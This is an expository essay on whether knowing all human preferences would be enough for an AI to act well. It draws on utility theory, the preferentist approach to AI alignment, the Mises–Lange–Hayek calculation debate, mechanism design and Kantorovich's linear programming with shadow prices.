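# Whether complete knowledge of human preferences suffices for AI to act well

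## What it would mean to know all human preferences

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act in accordance with the values of one or more people. Values are hard to define, so researchers often work instead with preferences, which people express when they compare options or choose between them. The sufficiency claim is that an agent with complete knowledge of human preferences has all the knowledge of ends it needs to act well. Economists disputed a version of this claim in their debate over central planning, and moral philosophers dispute another when they ask whether a person's good consists in getting what that person wants.

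Suppose an AI assistant manages the budget of a family of four. The parents give it $4,000 a month, and it knows everything each of them wants, children included. The father wants a quieter flat and cigarettes. The mother wants to retrain as a nurse. The son wants a phone, and the daughter wants cello lessons and wants her brother not to have a phone. The assistant still has to find out what the lessons cost and whether the nursing course leads to a job. It also needs some way to weigh the son's wish against his sister's, and perhaps a view on whether cigarettes are good for the father merely because he wants them. Complete knowledge of preferences would include more or less of this depending on what a preference is.

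### Preferences, stated and revealed

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone, compares one item with another, and concerns value rather than fact. The daughter's wish for cello lessons becomes a preference only when she ranks the lessons above something else, such as a summer camp at the same price. Preferences are more useful to the assistant than a list of wants, because a list of wants leaves out what each person would give up. A person who finds two options equally good is indifferent between them.

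The ranking does not show why someone prefers one option to another. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the same ranking can represent how someone tends to choose, what they like, or their considered judgement about which option is better overall.

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states, though most economists did not go that far. One difficulty is that people also have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which prize they win in a lottery, and an observer has to ask about those.

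Choices also do not always reveal preferences. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) gives the example of a customer who buys a bottle in a large wine shop. The bottle is almost certainly not the customer's favourite wine in the shop, because nobody searches every shelf. A person who picks a screwdriver with a red handle may not care about the colour. For Dean, inferring a preference from a choice therefore depends on a model of the chooser, which can be wrong.

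### When numbers can represent preferences

A utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning numbers to options. In an ordinal utility function, only the order of the numbers matters. The number assigned to A, u(A), is no greater than u(B) exactly when the person finds B at least as good as A. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 therefore represent the same ranking of three options as 1, 2 and 900. Utility in this sense is not an amount of pleasure, though earlier economists thought of it that way until Vilfredo Pareto objected that they had no accurate way to measure pleasure and should confine themselves to order.

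For a finite set of options, an ordinal utility function exists if and only if the preferences meet two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states as axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

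With finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are enough to give the options scores that match the person's ranking. Each option's score can be the number of options, itself included, that the person ranks no higher than it. Completeness gives every option a place relative to every other, and transitivity ensures that a better option matches or beats everything a worse one does, so the scores follow the ranking. With infinitely many options, the two conditions are not always enough. Gérard Debreu's counterexample, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, is a person who gives one good absolute priority over another, so that no amount of the second makes up for any loss of the first.

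The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, a dealer can get her to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, which leaves her with the same stamp and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that she will keep paying regardless of her earlier swaps. Completeness has weaker support. Few people could rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires them to.

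Ordinal numbers are not enough for choosing between gambles. Suppose one gamble offers even chances of options numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of options numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But an ordinal scale represents only the order of the options, so the 5 could be replaced with 10, which would raise the second gamble's average to 5. To compare gambles, an agent needs a cardinal utility function, which also represents how far apart the options are.

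Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to build a utility function from a person's preferences between lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To place Bangkok on a scale from 0 (Amsterdam) to 1 (Cardiff), one finds the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that the traveller considers exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 0.75.

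The method works if preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and two further axioms. Continuity requires that, if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two the person prefers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, which is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the function is otherwise unique.

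### The case in which knowledge is enough

Suppose the mother of the family is travelling alone. The assistant knows her preferences over all outcomes and lotteries, knows the true probabilities, and has unlimited computing power. Three tickets are on sale at the same price, and she cares only about where she ends up.

| Ticket | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Expected utility with 0, 0.75 and 1 | Average with the ordinal labels 0, 1 and 2 |
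|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Standby | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| Flexible | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.825 | 1.5 |

The assistant should buy the flexible ticket. Changing the scale of the utilities doesn't change this choice. With utilities of 1, 4 and 5, the tickets score 4, 4.2 and 4.3. The last column shows the scores for an assistant that knows only how she ranks the three cities and numbers them 0, 1 and 2. It would buy the standby ticket, which she likes less than the flexible one.

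The sufficiency claim is true in this example because the example defines acting well as giving her what she ranks highest. Hayek (1945) described the same situation for a whole economy in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He wrote that, given the preferences, the relevant information and the available means, the problem that remains is "purely one of logic", but he denied that any planner is ever in that position.

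This result depends less on the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms than one might expect. People often violate one of those axioms, independence, as in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people choose 2,400 dollars for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people choose a 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400. No utility function gives both choices the higher expected utility, because the first requires 0.34u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0), and the second requires the reverse.

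An assistant that knew such a person's complete ranking of gambles could still pick the one they rank highest. The only drawback is that it would have to know the ranking gamble by gamble, because it couldn't store one number for each outcome and calculate the ranking from those, as a utility function would allow.

Other features of the example are harder to give up. It depends on six assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

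- The assistant knows the means and their consequences. If the standby ticket gave an 85% chance of Cardiff, it would be the right one to buy, though none of the mother's preferences had changed.
- It can compute the answer. Three tickets are no trouble, but a hundred yes-or-no purchases make about 10^30 possible baskets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can tractably compute choices that comply with the axioms.
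- Her ranking is complete. She may have no settled view on whether the nursing course is better or worse than more time with her children.
- There is only one person. The father might rank the cities as she does and accept the same lotteries, yet see Cardiff as the best of a bad lot where she sees a dream come true. Their utility functions would be identical, and would not show which of them to send.
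- The assistant has read her preferences correctly from what she says and does.
- Satisfying her preferences is good. A person can want something out of ignorance, or want harm to come to someone else.

The last two assumptions are in tension. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people choose partly out of concern for others, or from commitment to a tradition or a moral idea. If "preference" is defined broadly enough to explain all their choices, it will include much that has little to do with their own welfare. Narrowing the definition so that it measures welfare will leave many choices unexplained.

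Welfare economics nonetheless relied on most of these assumptions for decades. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, an article on behavioural economics, the consensus before the 1980s was that people's preferences were complete, consistent, independent of context and revealed in choice, and that they gave an ordinal measure of welfare. Behavioural research has since found systematic patterns in people's choices that contradict consistency and independence of context.

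### The preferentist approach to AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI alignment researchers adopted much of this framework, in what they call the preferentist approach. They divide the approach into four theses. The first, a descriptive thesis, is that human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. The second is that rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and that people should design and analyse AI systems by that standard. The last two define alignment. An AI system aligned with one person acts to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and a system aligned with several people does the same for their aggregate preferences.

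Most alignment methods assume at least two of these four views, which are a cluster rather than a single theory. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's outputs, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons and then train the model to score highly on it. This procedure makes sense only if the reward function models people's preferences reasonably well and maximising it is the right aim.

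The paper's main objection is that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. Expected utility theory doesn't explain where preferences should come from or which of them are acceptable. Proponents of the objection grant that it has limits. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort, so a single scale can represent their preferences well. The family's assistant could safely do the weekly shopping on this basis, but it could not safely handle the mother's change of career the same way. For an assistant with so wide a scope, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would make the target the norms of a good assistant instead of her preferences.

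How common the approach is in practice is an empirical question. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026) in Munich says that most widely deployed systems rest on the assumption that to follow preferences is to follow values, but it cites Zhi-Xuan's paper for this and so adds no independent evidence. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four highly cited papers on training models with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt centrally with value alignment. Two of the co-authors read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions.

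The review found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Most (82%) used preferences to represent values, while 9% based values on principles. About 90% treated values as measurable, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 91% named no specific group of people whose values the system should follow. The review quotes an exception from one of its four starting papers, on training GPT-3 to follow instructions. That paper states that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of its labellers and researchers, not to human values at large.

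These figures probably overstate the dominance of preferences in alignment research as a whole. A search that begins with four papers on learning from human feedback will mostly find papers that use preference data, and Smart and colleagues note that utility maximisation is built into such methods. The sample also ends in 2024. The review reports average agreement of around 85% among its readers, but its question-by-question figures average about 70%. Agreement was 86% on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles and 75% on whether it defined values at all, so the finding on preferences is firmer than the one on definitions.

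A missing definition is not always a fault. In one of the reviewed papers, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI explicitly assume that developers can align a superhuman research model well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving the philosophical questions of human values. That assumption may be reasonable when the aim is to rule out disasters that nearly everyone would rank last, but it is little help to an assistant that has to choose between the cello lessons and the nursing course.

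## A planner who knows every consumer's wants: Mises, Lange and Hayek

When the family's assistant compares the cello lessons with the nursing course, it can look up what each costs. The cello teacher's fee reflects the rent of a studio and what the teacher could earn doing other work, but the assistant needs only the price. An assistant in charge of a whole economy would lack many such prices, because if it controlled all the steel, land and machinery, nobody would buy or sell them.

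The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises raised this difficulty in 1920 against socialists who wanted the community to own all means of production. His essay started the socialist calculation debate, about whether a central planner could use resources sensibly even if it knew what everyone wanted.

### Mises's argument

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, accepted that a socialist state could have a market in consumer goods. People receive coupons for goods and may trade what they get. A teetotaller can trade beer for something else, and if smokers exchange five cigarettes for one cigar, the authorities cannot fairly hand out rations as though a cigar were worth three cigarettes. Money can circulate in these trades. The authorities can learn from them which goods people want more urgently, and make more of those goods.

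The rest of the argument concerns producer goods, which are the materials, machines and half-finished products that go into making other things.

1. People can rank finished goods without any arithmetic. They can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and can decide whether they would rather have 1,000 of wine or 500 of oil.
2. Most factories make producer goods, and a producer good usually has many possible uses.
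3. To reach an end at the least expense, a planner has to compare different combinations of producer goods, which requires a common unit.
4. In a market economy, money prices provide the unit. Producer goods have such prices because their owners exchange them.
5. If the state owns all producer goods, nobody exchanges them, and they have no prices.
6. The planner therefore cannot tell which of two ways of reaching a known end is cheaper.

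Mises wrote that knowing exactly which goods people need most is "but one of the two necessary prerequisites" for economic calculation. The other is a valuation of the means of production.

Many socialists proposed replacing money with hours of labour as the unit of account. Mises imagined two products that each take ten hours to make, including the hour needed to extract each unit of raw material. The first takes eight hours and two units of the material, and the second takes nine hours and one unit. Labour accounting gives both products the same value, although the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce. It also needs an exchange rate between a surgeon's hour and a porter's. Wages set this rate in a market, but a planner would have to invent it. Mises also rejected units of satisfaction. He argued that people rank goods but do not measure their value, and that a second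 loaf is worth less to its owner than the first.

Mises made two exceptions. The head of a self-sufficient household can follow each process from beginning to end and judge directly which yields more. An economy in which nothing ever changed could keep repeating the arrangement it inherited from a market, though he thought that no real economy stands still and that the transition to socialism would itself change incomes and demand.

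### Two routes for a railway

Mises's main example is a new railway, but he gives no figures. Suppose engineers propose two routes between the same towns, a tunnel through a mountain and a detour around it, with equal journey times. Labour costs $25 an hour.

| | Tunnel | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 3,000 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes |
| Labour | 400,000 hours | 300,000 hours |
| Cost with steel at $1,000 a tonne | $13.0 million | $12.5 million |
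| Cost with steel at $1,500 a tonne | $14.5 million | $15.0 million |

The detour takes 2,000 more tonnes of steel but saves 100,000 hours of labour, so it is cheaper if a tonne of steel is worth less than 50 hours of labour. The planner can know that everyone wants the railway and still not know which route to build, because both routes satisfy that want equally well.

Mises himself mentioned that the planner might find the missing rate by valuing a producer good according to which wants would go unsatisfied if some of it were withdrawn. He added only that this value could not be expressed as a money price.

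A planner may be able to compare the two routes without market prices. Suppose that steel's only other use is in stoves, with ten made from each tonne, and that labour's only other use is in haircuts, with two given per hour. Building the detour instead of the tunnel then means 20,000 fewer stoves and 200,000 more haircuts. If people value a stove as much as eight haircuts, the lost stoves are worth 160,000 haircuts, so the detour is the better route. A tonne of steel is worth 80 haircuts, or 40 hours of labour. This is the same rate as in the first line of costs, where steel sells for $1,000, but the planner has found it without anyone trading steel. Economists call the values a planner computes from a plan in this way shadow prices.

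Step 6 therefore does not follow logically from step 5. The planner needs a rate at which one input can replace another, and exchange is only one way to get it. The example is easy because each input has a single alternative use. In a real economy, steel goes into machines that make other machines, and the value of each depends on the value of the others.

The calculation also uses more knowledge of preferences than Mises granted in the 1920 essay. A planner who knew only that people want the railway most, then stoves, then haircuts could not do it, because that list doesn't show how many haircuts make up for a stove. A complete ranking of combinations of goods would show this. Even then, the rate will differ from person to person until people can swap coupons, and the rate they arrive at will depend on how many coupons each person started with. A planner who uses that rate has therefore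 accepted some distribution of income.

### What *Human Action* grants the director

Mises returned to the subject in *Human Action*, his treatise of 1949, where he was much more explicit about what the planner may know. In the part entitled *Social Cooperation Without a Market*, he imagines a single director of the economy and grants the director the following:

- all the technological knowledge of the age;
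- a complete inventory of the available material factors of production;
- a list of all the available workers;
- experts who answer every question on these matters correctly;
- a settled ranking of ultimate ends.

The ranking of ends is the director's own. Mises sets aside whether the population approves of it, though he is willing to suppose that a "mysterious power" has made everybody agree. The director is therefore not quite the agent of the sufficiency claim, who would know what each person prefers and face all their disagreements. The director's position is easier in one respect, because there is no need to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Mises insists that the remaining problem concerns only means, so his argument does not challenge the sufficiency claim, which is about knowledge of ends. But he denies that knowing the ends helps the director very much.

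Mises does not assume that the director is omniscient, which he says would be "nothing short of idiocy". He asks whether a mortal with a human mind could do the job. The director has every fact in the experts' reports but has not worked out everything that follows from them.

Even with all this knowledge, the director cannot choose how to build a house, because the methods differ in materials, labour, building time and durability. The director also could not rule out making a city's drinking water synthetically in factories, which chemists know how to do. Cities bring water in by aqueduct or purify what is nearby because synthetic water costs more, and Mises holds that one can establish this only by calculating in money.

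Some economists had proposed that the planner solve the equations that describe an economy in equilibrium, a state in which no further change in the use of resources would satisfy wants better. Mises replied that the planner would need to know the wants, stocks and techniques of that future state, but knows only today's. The existing factories were also built for older wants, using older techniques. Mises imagined a dictator of a mid-nineteenth-century country in central Europe who understands modern American technology perfectly. This dictator would know what kind of economy to aim for, but that would not be enough to work out what to build next year with the existing workshops.

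That is a good objection to a plan that describes only the final state, but a weaker one to a plan that starts from the existing workshops and chooses a sequence of steps. The second kind of plan needs forecasts, but so does a private investor, as Mises acknowledges. He notes that some railways would never have been built if their builders had foreseen the motor car. He treats such forecasting errors as a separate problem. His complaint is that the director cannot calculate even from present values and expectations, whatever they are.

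In the railway example, though, values, techniques and stocks were enough to determine the answer. Mises may mean only that a human director could not carry out the same reasoning for millions of goods, which is plausible, but he has not shown that no mind could. In a footnote, he dismisses electronic computers as irrelevant, arguing that the equations would be the wrong ones anyway, but this leaves step-by-step plans unexamined.

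### Lange's trial prices

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist and socialist, thought a planner could price producer goods without private owners. He thanked Mises for making socialists face the problem and suggested putting a statue of him in the great hall of the Central Planning Board. In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), Lange proposed that the Board announce prices and correct them by trial and error.

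Consumers choose freely among goods at the announced prices, and workers choose jobs. Managers of state firms treat the prices as fixed. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay, they must keep costs as low as possible and set output so that the cost of the last unit equals its price. The Board then raises the price of anything in short supply, lowers the price of anything in surplus, and repeats this until supply matches demand everywhere. The first prices could be random, but Lange adds, in a passage quoted on the site Quotewise, that a real Board would start from the prices it inherited and make small changes. Theodore Groves and Roy Radner, in *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (1972), credit the first version of the procedure to the Italian economist Enrico Barone.

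If the Board announces $1,500 for a tonne of steel, the railway's managers choose the tunnel and stove factories cut their orders. Steel piles up, so the Board lowers the price. Below $1,250, the managers switch to the detour. Nobody on the Board has to know how much people like stoves or how engineers dig tunnels. Lange's scheme uses reports of shortages and surpluses instead of the knowledge that the sufficiency claim assumes.

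The scheme can also fail for non-political reasons. Suppose 9,000 tonnes of steel are available and stove factories want about 5,000 at prices near $1,250. Above that price, total demand is at most about 8,000 tonnes, and steel is left over. Below it, demand jumps to at least 10,000, and there is a shortage. No price balances supply and demand, because the railway must choose either the tunnel or the detour. With thousands of projects these jumps would partly cancel out, but prices may not converge even when every good is divisible. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf constructed an economy with three goods and three consumers in which prices adjusted by this kind of rule circle the equilibrium forever. In the 1960s Lange acknowledged that he had assumed convergence, and wrote that real markets may fail to converge too. By then he preferred to solve the equations on a computer.

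Mises had anticipated part of the scheme in 1920. He wrote that a coal syndicate and the iron syndicate it supplies can form a price only if each owns its means of production, and that this would no longer be socialism. His argument is hard to accept as it stands, because the Board's price functions as a price by making managers economise on steel in proportion to its scarcity.

Mises later replied in *Human Action* that trial and error works only where people can recognise success. A man looking for his lost wallet knows when he has found it, and an entrepreneur recognises success by profit, but the director has no market prices from which to calculate profit. Yet Lange's Board does have a visible sign of error, either unsold steel or a queue for it.

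Mises had a stronger argument about investment. Managers who obey posted prices can run existing plants, but somebody has to decide which industries to expand and which to create. Under capitalism, investors make those decisions and lose their own money if they are wrong. A director who lent the state's funds to whichever manager promised the highest return would reward recklessness, because the managers have no property to lose. Lange came to a similar view of the limits of current prices but proposed a different remedy. Investment changes incomes, techniques and even wants (people wanted television sets only once there was a television industry), so he argued that planners should base long-term investment on computed future prices.

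The objection about recklessness concerns the managers' incentives. It would still apply if they knew everyone's preferences perfectly, but not if they were conscientious, however little they knew.

### Hayek and the scattered facts

Hayek, who had also criticised Lange's scheme, focused instead on where the planner's information comes from. Most of the facts that matter for production are details of local circumstances rather than scientific knowledge, such as which machine is idle this week, which ship is leaving half empty, and which employee could do a better job elsewhere. People on the spot know these things, often only briefly. Such facts are also hard to send to a central office, because compiling statistics means ignoring small differences of place and quality. A ministry may know that the country has 9,000 tonnes of steel without knowing that 400 of them are the wrong grade for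 rails and are lying beside a closed road.

Prices allow people to act on facts they have never heard of. In Hayek's example, either a new use for tin appears somewhere or a source of tin disappears. The price rises, and users of tin economise without knowing which happened. Users of its substitutes adjust in turn, as do users of substitutes for those, and only a few people need to know the original cause.

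Hayek conceded that none of this would matter to a mind that had all the data. Only a problem of logic would remain, and he thought it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind could solve it. But he thought even that mind would need something like prices, because without them it would have to solve the whole problem again for each small adjustment. In his account, the mind constructs these for itself as "rates of equivalence", which express how much one resource is worth in terms of another, such as the 40 hours of labour for a tonne of steel.

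Hayek made the concession more precise in a dispute with Joseph Schumpeter, who had argued that consumers, in valuing consumer goods, also value the means of producing them. Hayek answered that they don't. The value of steel depends on how much steel there is and what else it can make, as well as on how much people want stoves, and only someone who knew all these facts could work it out. So a planner who knows only preferences is as badly off in Hayek's account as in Mises's.

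The three planners differ in what they are supposed to have.

| | Mises's director of 1949 | Hayek's hypothetical single mind | Lange's Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | The director's own settled ranking | A given system of preferences | Unknown; consumers act on them in shops |
| Techniques and stocks | All known | All known | Known to managers, plant by plant |
| Rates between inputs | Missing | Deduced from the data | Found by trial and error |
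| Reasoning power | Human | Enough to deduce the answer | Enough to adjust prices |

Hayek's problem is that nobody has complete knowledge, so assuming complete knowledge removes it. Mises imagined a director with nearly the same knowledge and claimed that the problem remained. Either Mises was describing a second problem, or he or Hayek was wrong about what a fully informed planner could do.

### One problem or two

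Economists sympathetic to Mises and Hayek long treated their arguments as one. Don Lavoie's history of the debate, *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985), presents both men as arguing that competition between owners brings out knowledge no planner could otherwise obtain. Kirzner (1988) largely agreed that the Austrians understood the market as a process of discovery and that the socialists missed this, but he thought the Austrians came to see it clearly only through the debate. Boettke, Candela and Truitt's *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024) likewise presents the whole century of debate as the history of one problem, economic calculation.

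Mises Wire's *Socialism* recounts that Kirzner's article set off a second debate, in which Joseph Salerno and other economists associated with the Mises Institute objected to treating Mises's and Hayek's arguments as one. Salerno's best evidence, which he presents in an article on Mises Wire, is that Mises repeatedly assumed in *Human Action* that the planners had full knowledge of the economic data. That would be a strange assumption if the problem were a lack of such knowledge. Salerno argues that what planners lack is appraisement, the process in which entrepreneurs estimate what their products will sell for, bid against each other for materials and workers, and thereby produce the prices they all use to calculate.

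Leland Yeager, in *Mises and Hayek on calculation and knowledge* (1994), opposed the attempt to separate Mises's argument from Hayek's. The natural way to argue his case is to ask what a planner with perfect knowledge would have left to do besides arithmetic. Salerno understood Yeager to be accusing him of equating calculation with arithmetic. Yeager denied having said so, and Salerno conceded that Yeager had not used those words but thought the inference was fair.

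The texts are less clear-cut than Salerno suggests. Mises does grant the planner the data in 1949, but in his 1920 essay he also wrote that a single mind is too weak to grasp the importance of the countless producer goods, and that ownership by many people creates an intellectual division of labour. Both points are close to Hayek's. Hayek credited Mises with the thesis that a society with an extensive division of labour cannot do without the price system, and did not suggest that he was replacing that thesis with another.

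Salerno is right that Mises's problem differs from Hayek's, because Mises's can remain after Hayek's is solved. Someone may know the rules of chess and the position of every piece without knowing the best move. Likewise, a director may have all the data and still not know what a tonne of steel is worth. Yeager's side can answer that the worth of steel is also something the director doesn't know. That is true, but it makes "knowledge" cover both facts that nobody has reported and conclusions that nobody has drawn. The two need different remedies, better reporting for the facts and more reasoning for the conclusions.

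The railway example is a counterexample to Salerno's stronger claim, that calculation would remain impossible for planners with perfect knowledge of the data. In that example the data determine the rate, so a planner who can reason far enough will find it. A defender of the claim might reply that real producers have to judge an uncertain future, which they can't deduce from present data. But that is again a problem of missing facts, and Mises himself had set errors of foresight aside as a separate issue. His problem is best understood as distinct from the problem of missing facts, and as one for planners of limited ability. How much ability a planner would need is a question about computers and algorithms, and the answer matters for any proposal to have an AI plan production.

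A related dispute, over whether prices convey knowledge at all, seems less important. Salerno criticised Hayek's tin example on this point. Mises Wire's *A Recommendation for the Dehomogenization Debate* agrees with Salerno that there are two problems, but sees no reason to insist that prices carry no knowledge. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin double learns something about tin and can also use the new price in the accounts. Mises's argument about the second use doesn't require denying the first.

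### How little a price mechanism has to transmit

Hayek praised the price system for how little its participants need to know, but he gave no way to measure this. Leonid Hurwicz began to develop one in 1960. In his framework, each person knows only their own preferences and possessions. Someone announces a message, such as a list of prices and trades, and each person checks whether their own part is acceptable. If everybody accepts, the trades go ahead. The size of the mechanism is the number of independent numbers a message must contain.

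A price mechanism with L goods needs L − 1 prices, because one good serves as the numeraire, the unit in which the others are priced. Each person's trades take another L − 1 numbers, because the budget fixes the last one. The final person's trades follow from everyone else's, since every purchase must be matched by a sale. With N people the total is therefore (L − 1) + (N − 1)(L − 1), which equals N(L − 1). For 1,000 people and 100 goods, that is 99,000 numbers. Describing even one person's preferences over all possible quantities of 100 goods may take infinitely many.

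Hurwicz proved, as did Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter in 1974, that no mechanism of this kind can always reach an efficient result using fewer numbers than the price mechanism. A result is efficient if nobody could gain without somebody else losing. The proof needs technical conditions to rule out tricks such as encoding two numbers in the alternate digits of one. In 1982 James Jordan proved that the price mechanism is the only efficient mechanism that uses this few numbers and leaves no participant worse off than before trading. These theorems give Hayek's remark about economy of knowledge an exact meaning, at least for an economy with divisible goods, preferences that favour mixtures over extremes, and no side effects on third parties.

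The theorems measure what it takes to confirm an efficient plan, but finding one can be much harder. In Scarf's three-good economy, a message of modest size would verify the equilibrium at once, but a Board that raised and lowered prices by Lange's rule would never reach it. The theorems also assume that people answer honestly. Hurwicz showed in 1972 that under any efficient mechanism that leaves nobody worse off than before trading, a trader in a small economy can sometimes gain by misrepresenting their preferences. Efficiency is also a weak standard, since an outcome in which one person owns nearly everything can meet it.

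Many more prices may be needed when goods come in whole units and are worth more in combination. A rail licence for one stretch of track, for example, may be worthless without the next. In 2006 Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal studied how to divide indivisible items so as to get the greatest total value. They proved that any procedure that finds the best division must also reveal prices at which each person would choose exactly the items that the division gives them. In general these prices differ from person to person, and every combination of items needs its own price, because the price of a combination need not be the sum of the prices of its parts. For two people and 30 items, that makes 2^30 − 1 prices, or more than a billion. Nisan and Segal also found that the communication required can grow exponentially with the number of items even if the procedure only has to guarantee a larger share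 of the possible value than auctioning all the items as a single lot would.

Their theorem partly supports Mises, because anyone who establishes that an allocation is the best one has also found prices for it. But the theorem does not require the prices to come from trade, or anyone to own the items. A planner who already knew both people's values for every combination of items could work out the division and its prices without asking them anything, provided the planner could handle a billion values for each person.

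## Computing an economic plan, from Kantorovich to AI

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to calculate prices from a production plan. The Plywood Trust, a state enterprise, had asked his institute in Leningrad how to divide work among eight peeling machines. Each machine could peel five kinds of wood, at different speeds. The state plan fixed the mix of output, from 10% of the first kind to 36% of the fourth, and the Trust wanted as much output as possible in those proportions.

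The simplest plan has every machine peel all five kinds of wood in the planned proportions. Kantorovich (1960), in *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, the English translation of his report, describes a plan that produced 5% more with the same machines. Four machines each peeled one kind of wood, and the other four each peeled two.

His method is easier to follow in a smaller example from the same report. A workshop makes an item from one part A and one part B, and each of its machines can make either part.

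| Machine | Number | Part A per day, each | Part B per day, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milling machine | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Turret lathe | 3 | 20 | 30 |
| Automatic lathe | 1 | 30 | 80 |

If every machine makes equal numbers of both parts, the workshop finishes 77 items a day. Kantorovich instead gives each part a number, which he called a resolving multiplier. A machine's score on a part is its daily output of that part times the multiplier, and each machine makes the part on which it scores higher. With multipliers of 2 for part A and 1 for part B, a turret lathe scores 40 on A and 30 on B, so the turret lathes make only A. The automatic lathe scores 60 on A and 80 on B, so it makes only B. The milling machines score 20 on both and divide their time so that the workshop makes as many of A as of B. This plan finishes 86 items a day. In it, one part A is worth two part Bs, although nobody has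 bought or sold either.

Problems of this kind are now called linear programs. The goal is to maximize a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. According to van de Panne and Rahnama's *The First Algorithm for Linear Programming*, Kantorovich's method is equivalent to a version of the simplex method, which George Dantzig later developed in the United States.

### Prices without trade

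Suppose a planner has 100 tonnes of steel and 80 worker-months of labour, and can make stoves and bicycles. A batch of stoves takes 2 tonnes of steel and 1 worker-month, and a batch of bicycles takes 1 tonne and 2 worker-months. The planner counts a batch of stoves as worth 3 and a batch of bicycles as worth 4. With x batches of stoves and y of bicycles, the problem is to maximise 3x + 4y subject to:

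- steel: 2x + y ≤ 100
- labour: x + 2y ≤ 80
- x and y are not negative.

The best plan uses up both resources. Solving 2x + y = 100 and x + 2y = 80 gives x = 40 and y = 20, with a value of 200.

The shadow prices are those at which the inputs to each product cost exactly what the product is worth. If p is the price of a tonne of steel and q the price of a worker-month, then 2p + q = 3 and p + 2q = 4, so p is 2/3 and q is 5/3. With one more tonne of steel, the best plan would be 40⅔ batches of stoves and 19⅔ of bicycles, and its value would rise by 2/3, the price of the steel.

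We can also use the prices to prove that no other plan is better. For any x and y, 3x + 4y equals 2/3 of the steel used plus 5/3 of the labour used. No plan can use more than 100 tonnes and 80 worker-months, so no plan can be worth more than 66⅔ + 133⅓ = 200.

Suppose engineers offer two new ways to make bicycles. Each saves one worker-month per batch, but one takes 2 extra tonnes of steel and the other takes 3.

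| Method for a batch of bicycles | Steel | Labour | Cost at shadow prices | Worth | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 1 | 2 | 4.00 | 4 | In use |
| First new method | 3 | 1 | 3.67 | 4 | Accept |
| Second new method | 4 | 1 | 4.33 | 4 | Reject |

A worker-month is worth 2.5 tonnes of steel, so saving one is worth giving up 2 tonnes but not 3. The planner can decide this without recalculating the plan.

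Deciding how much to use the accepted method requires recalculating the plan, because the prices change as the plan does. The new best plan makes 28 batches of bicycles by the old method, 24 by the new one and no stoves. Its value is 208, and the prices are now 0.8 for steel and 1.6 for labour.

### What the calculation answers in Mises

Shadow prices give the planner the common unit that Mises said a planner would lack. In the railway example each input had only one other use, but a linear program can be solved for the rates of all inputs together, even when some inputs are used to make others. Koopmans, who shared the 1975 economics prize with Kantorovich, said in his Nobel lecture that an optimal plan yields one shadow price for each resource, intermediate commodity or end-product.

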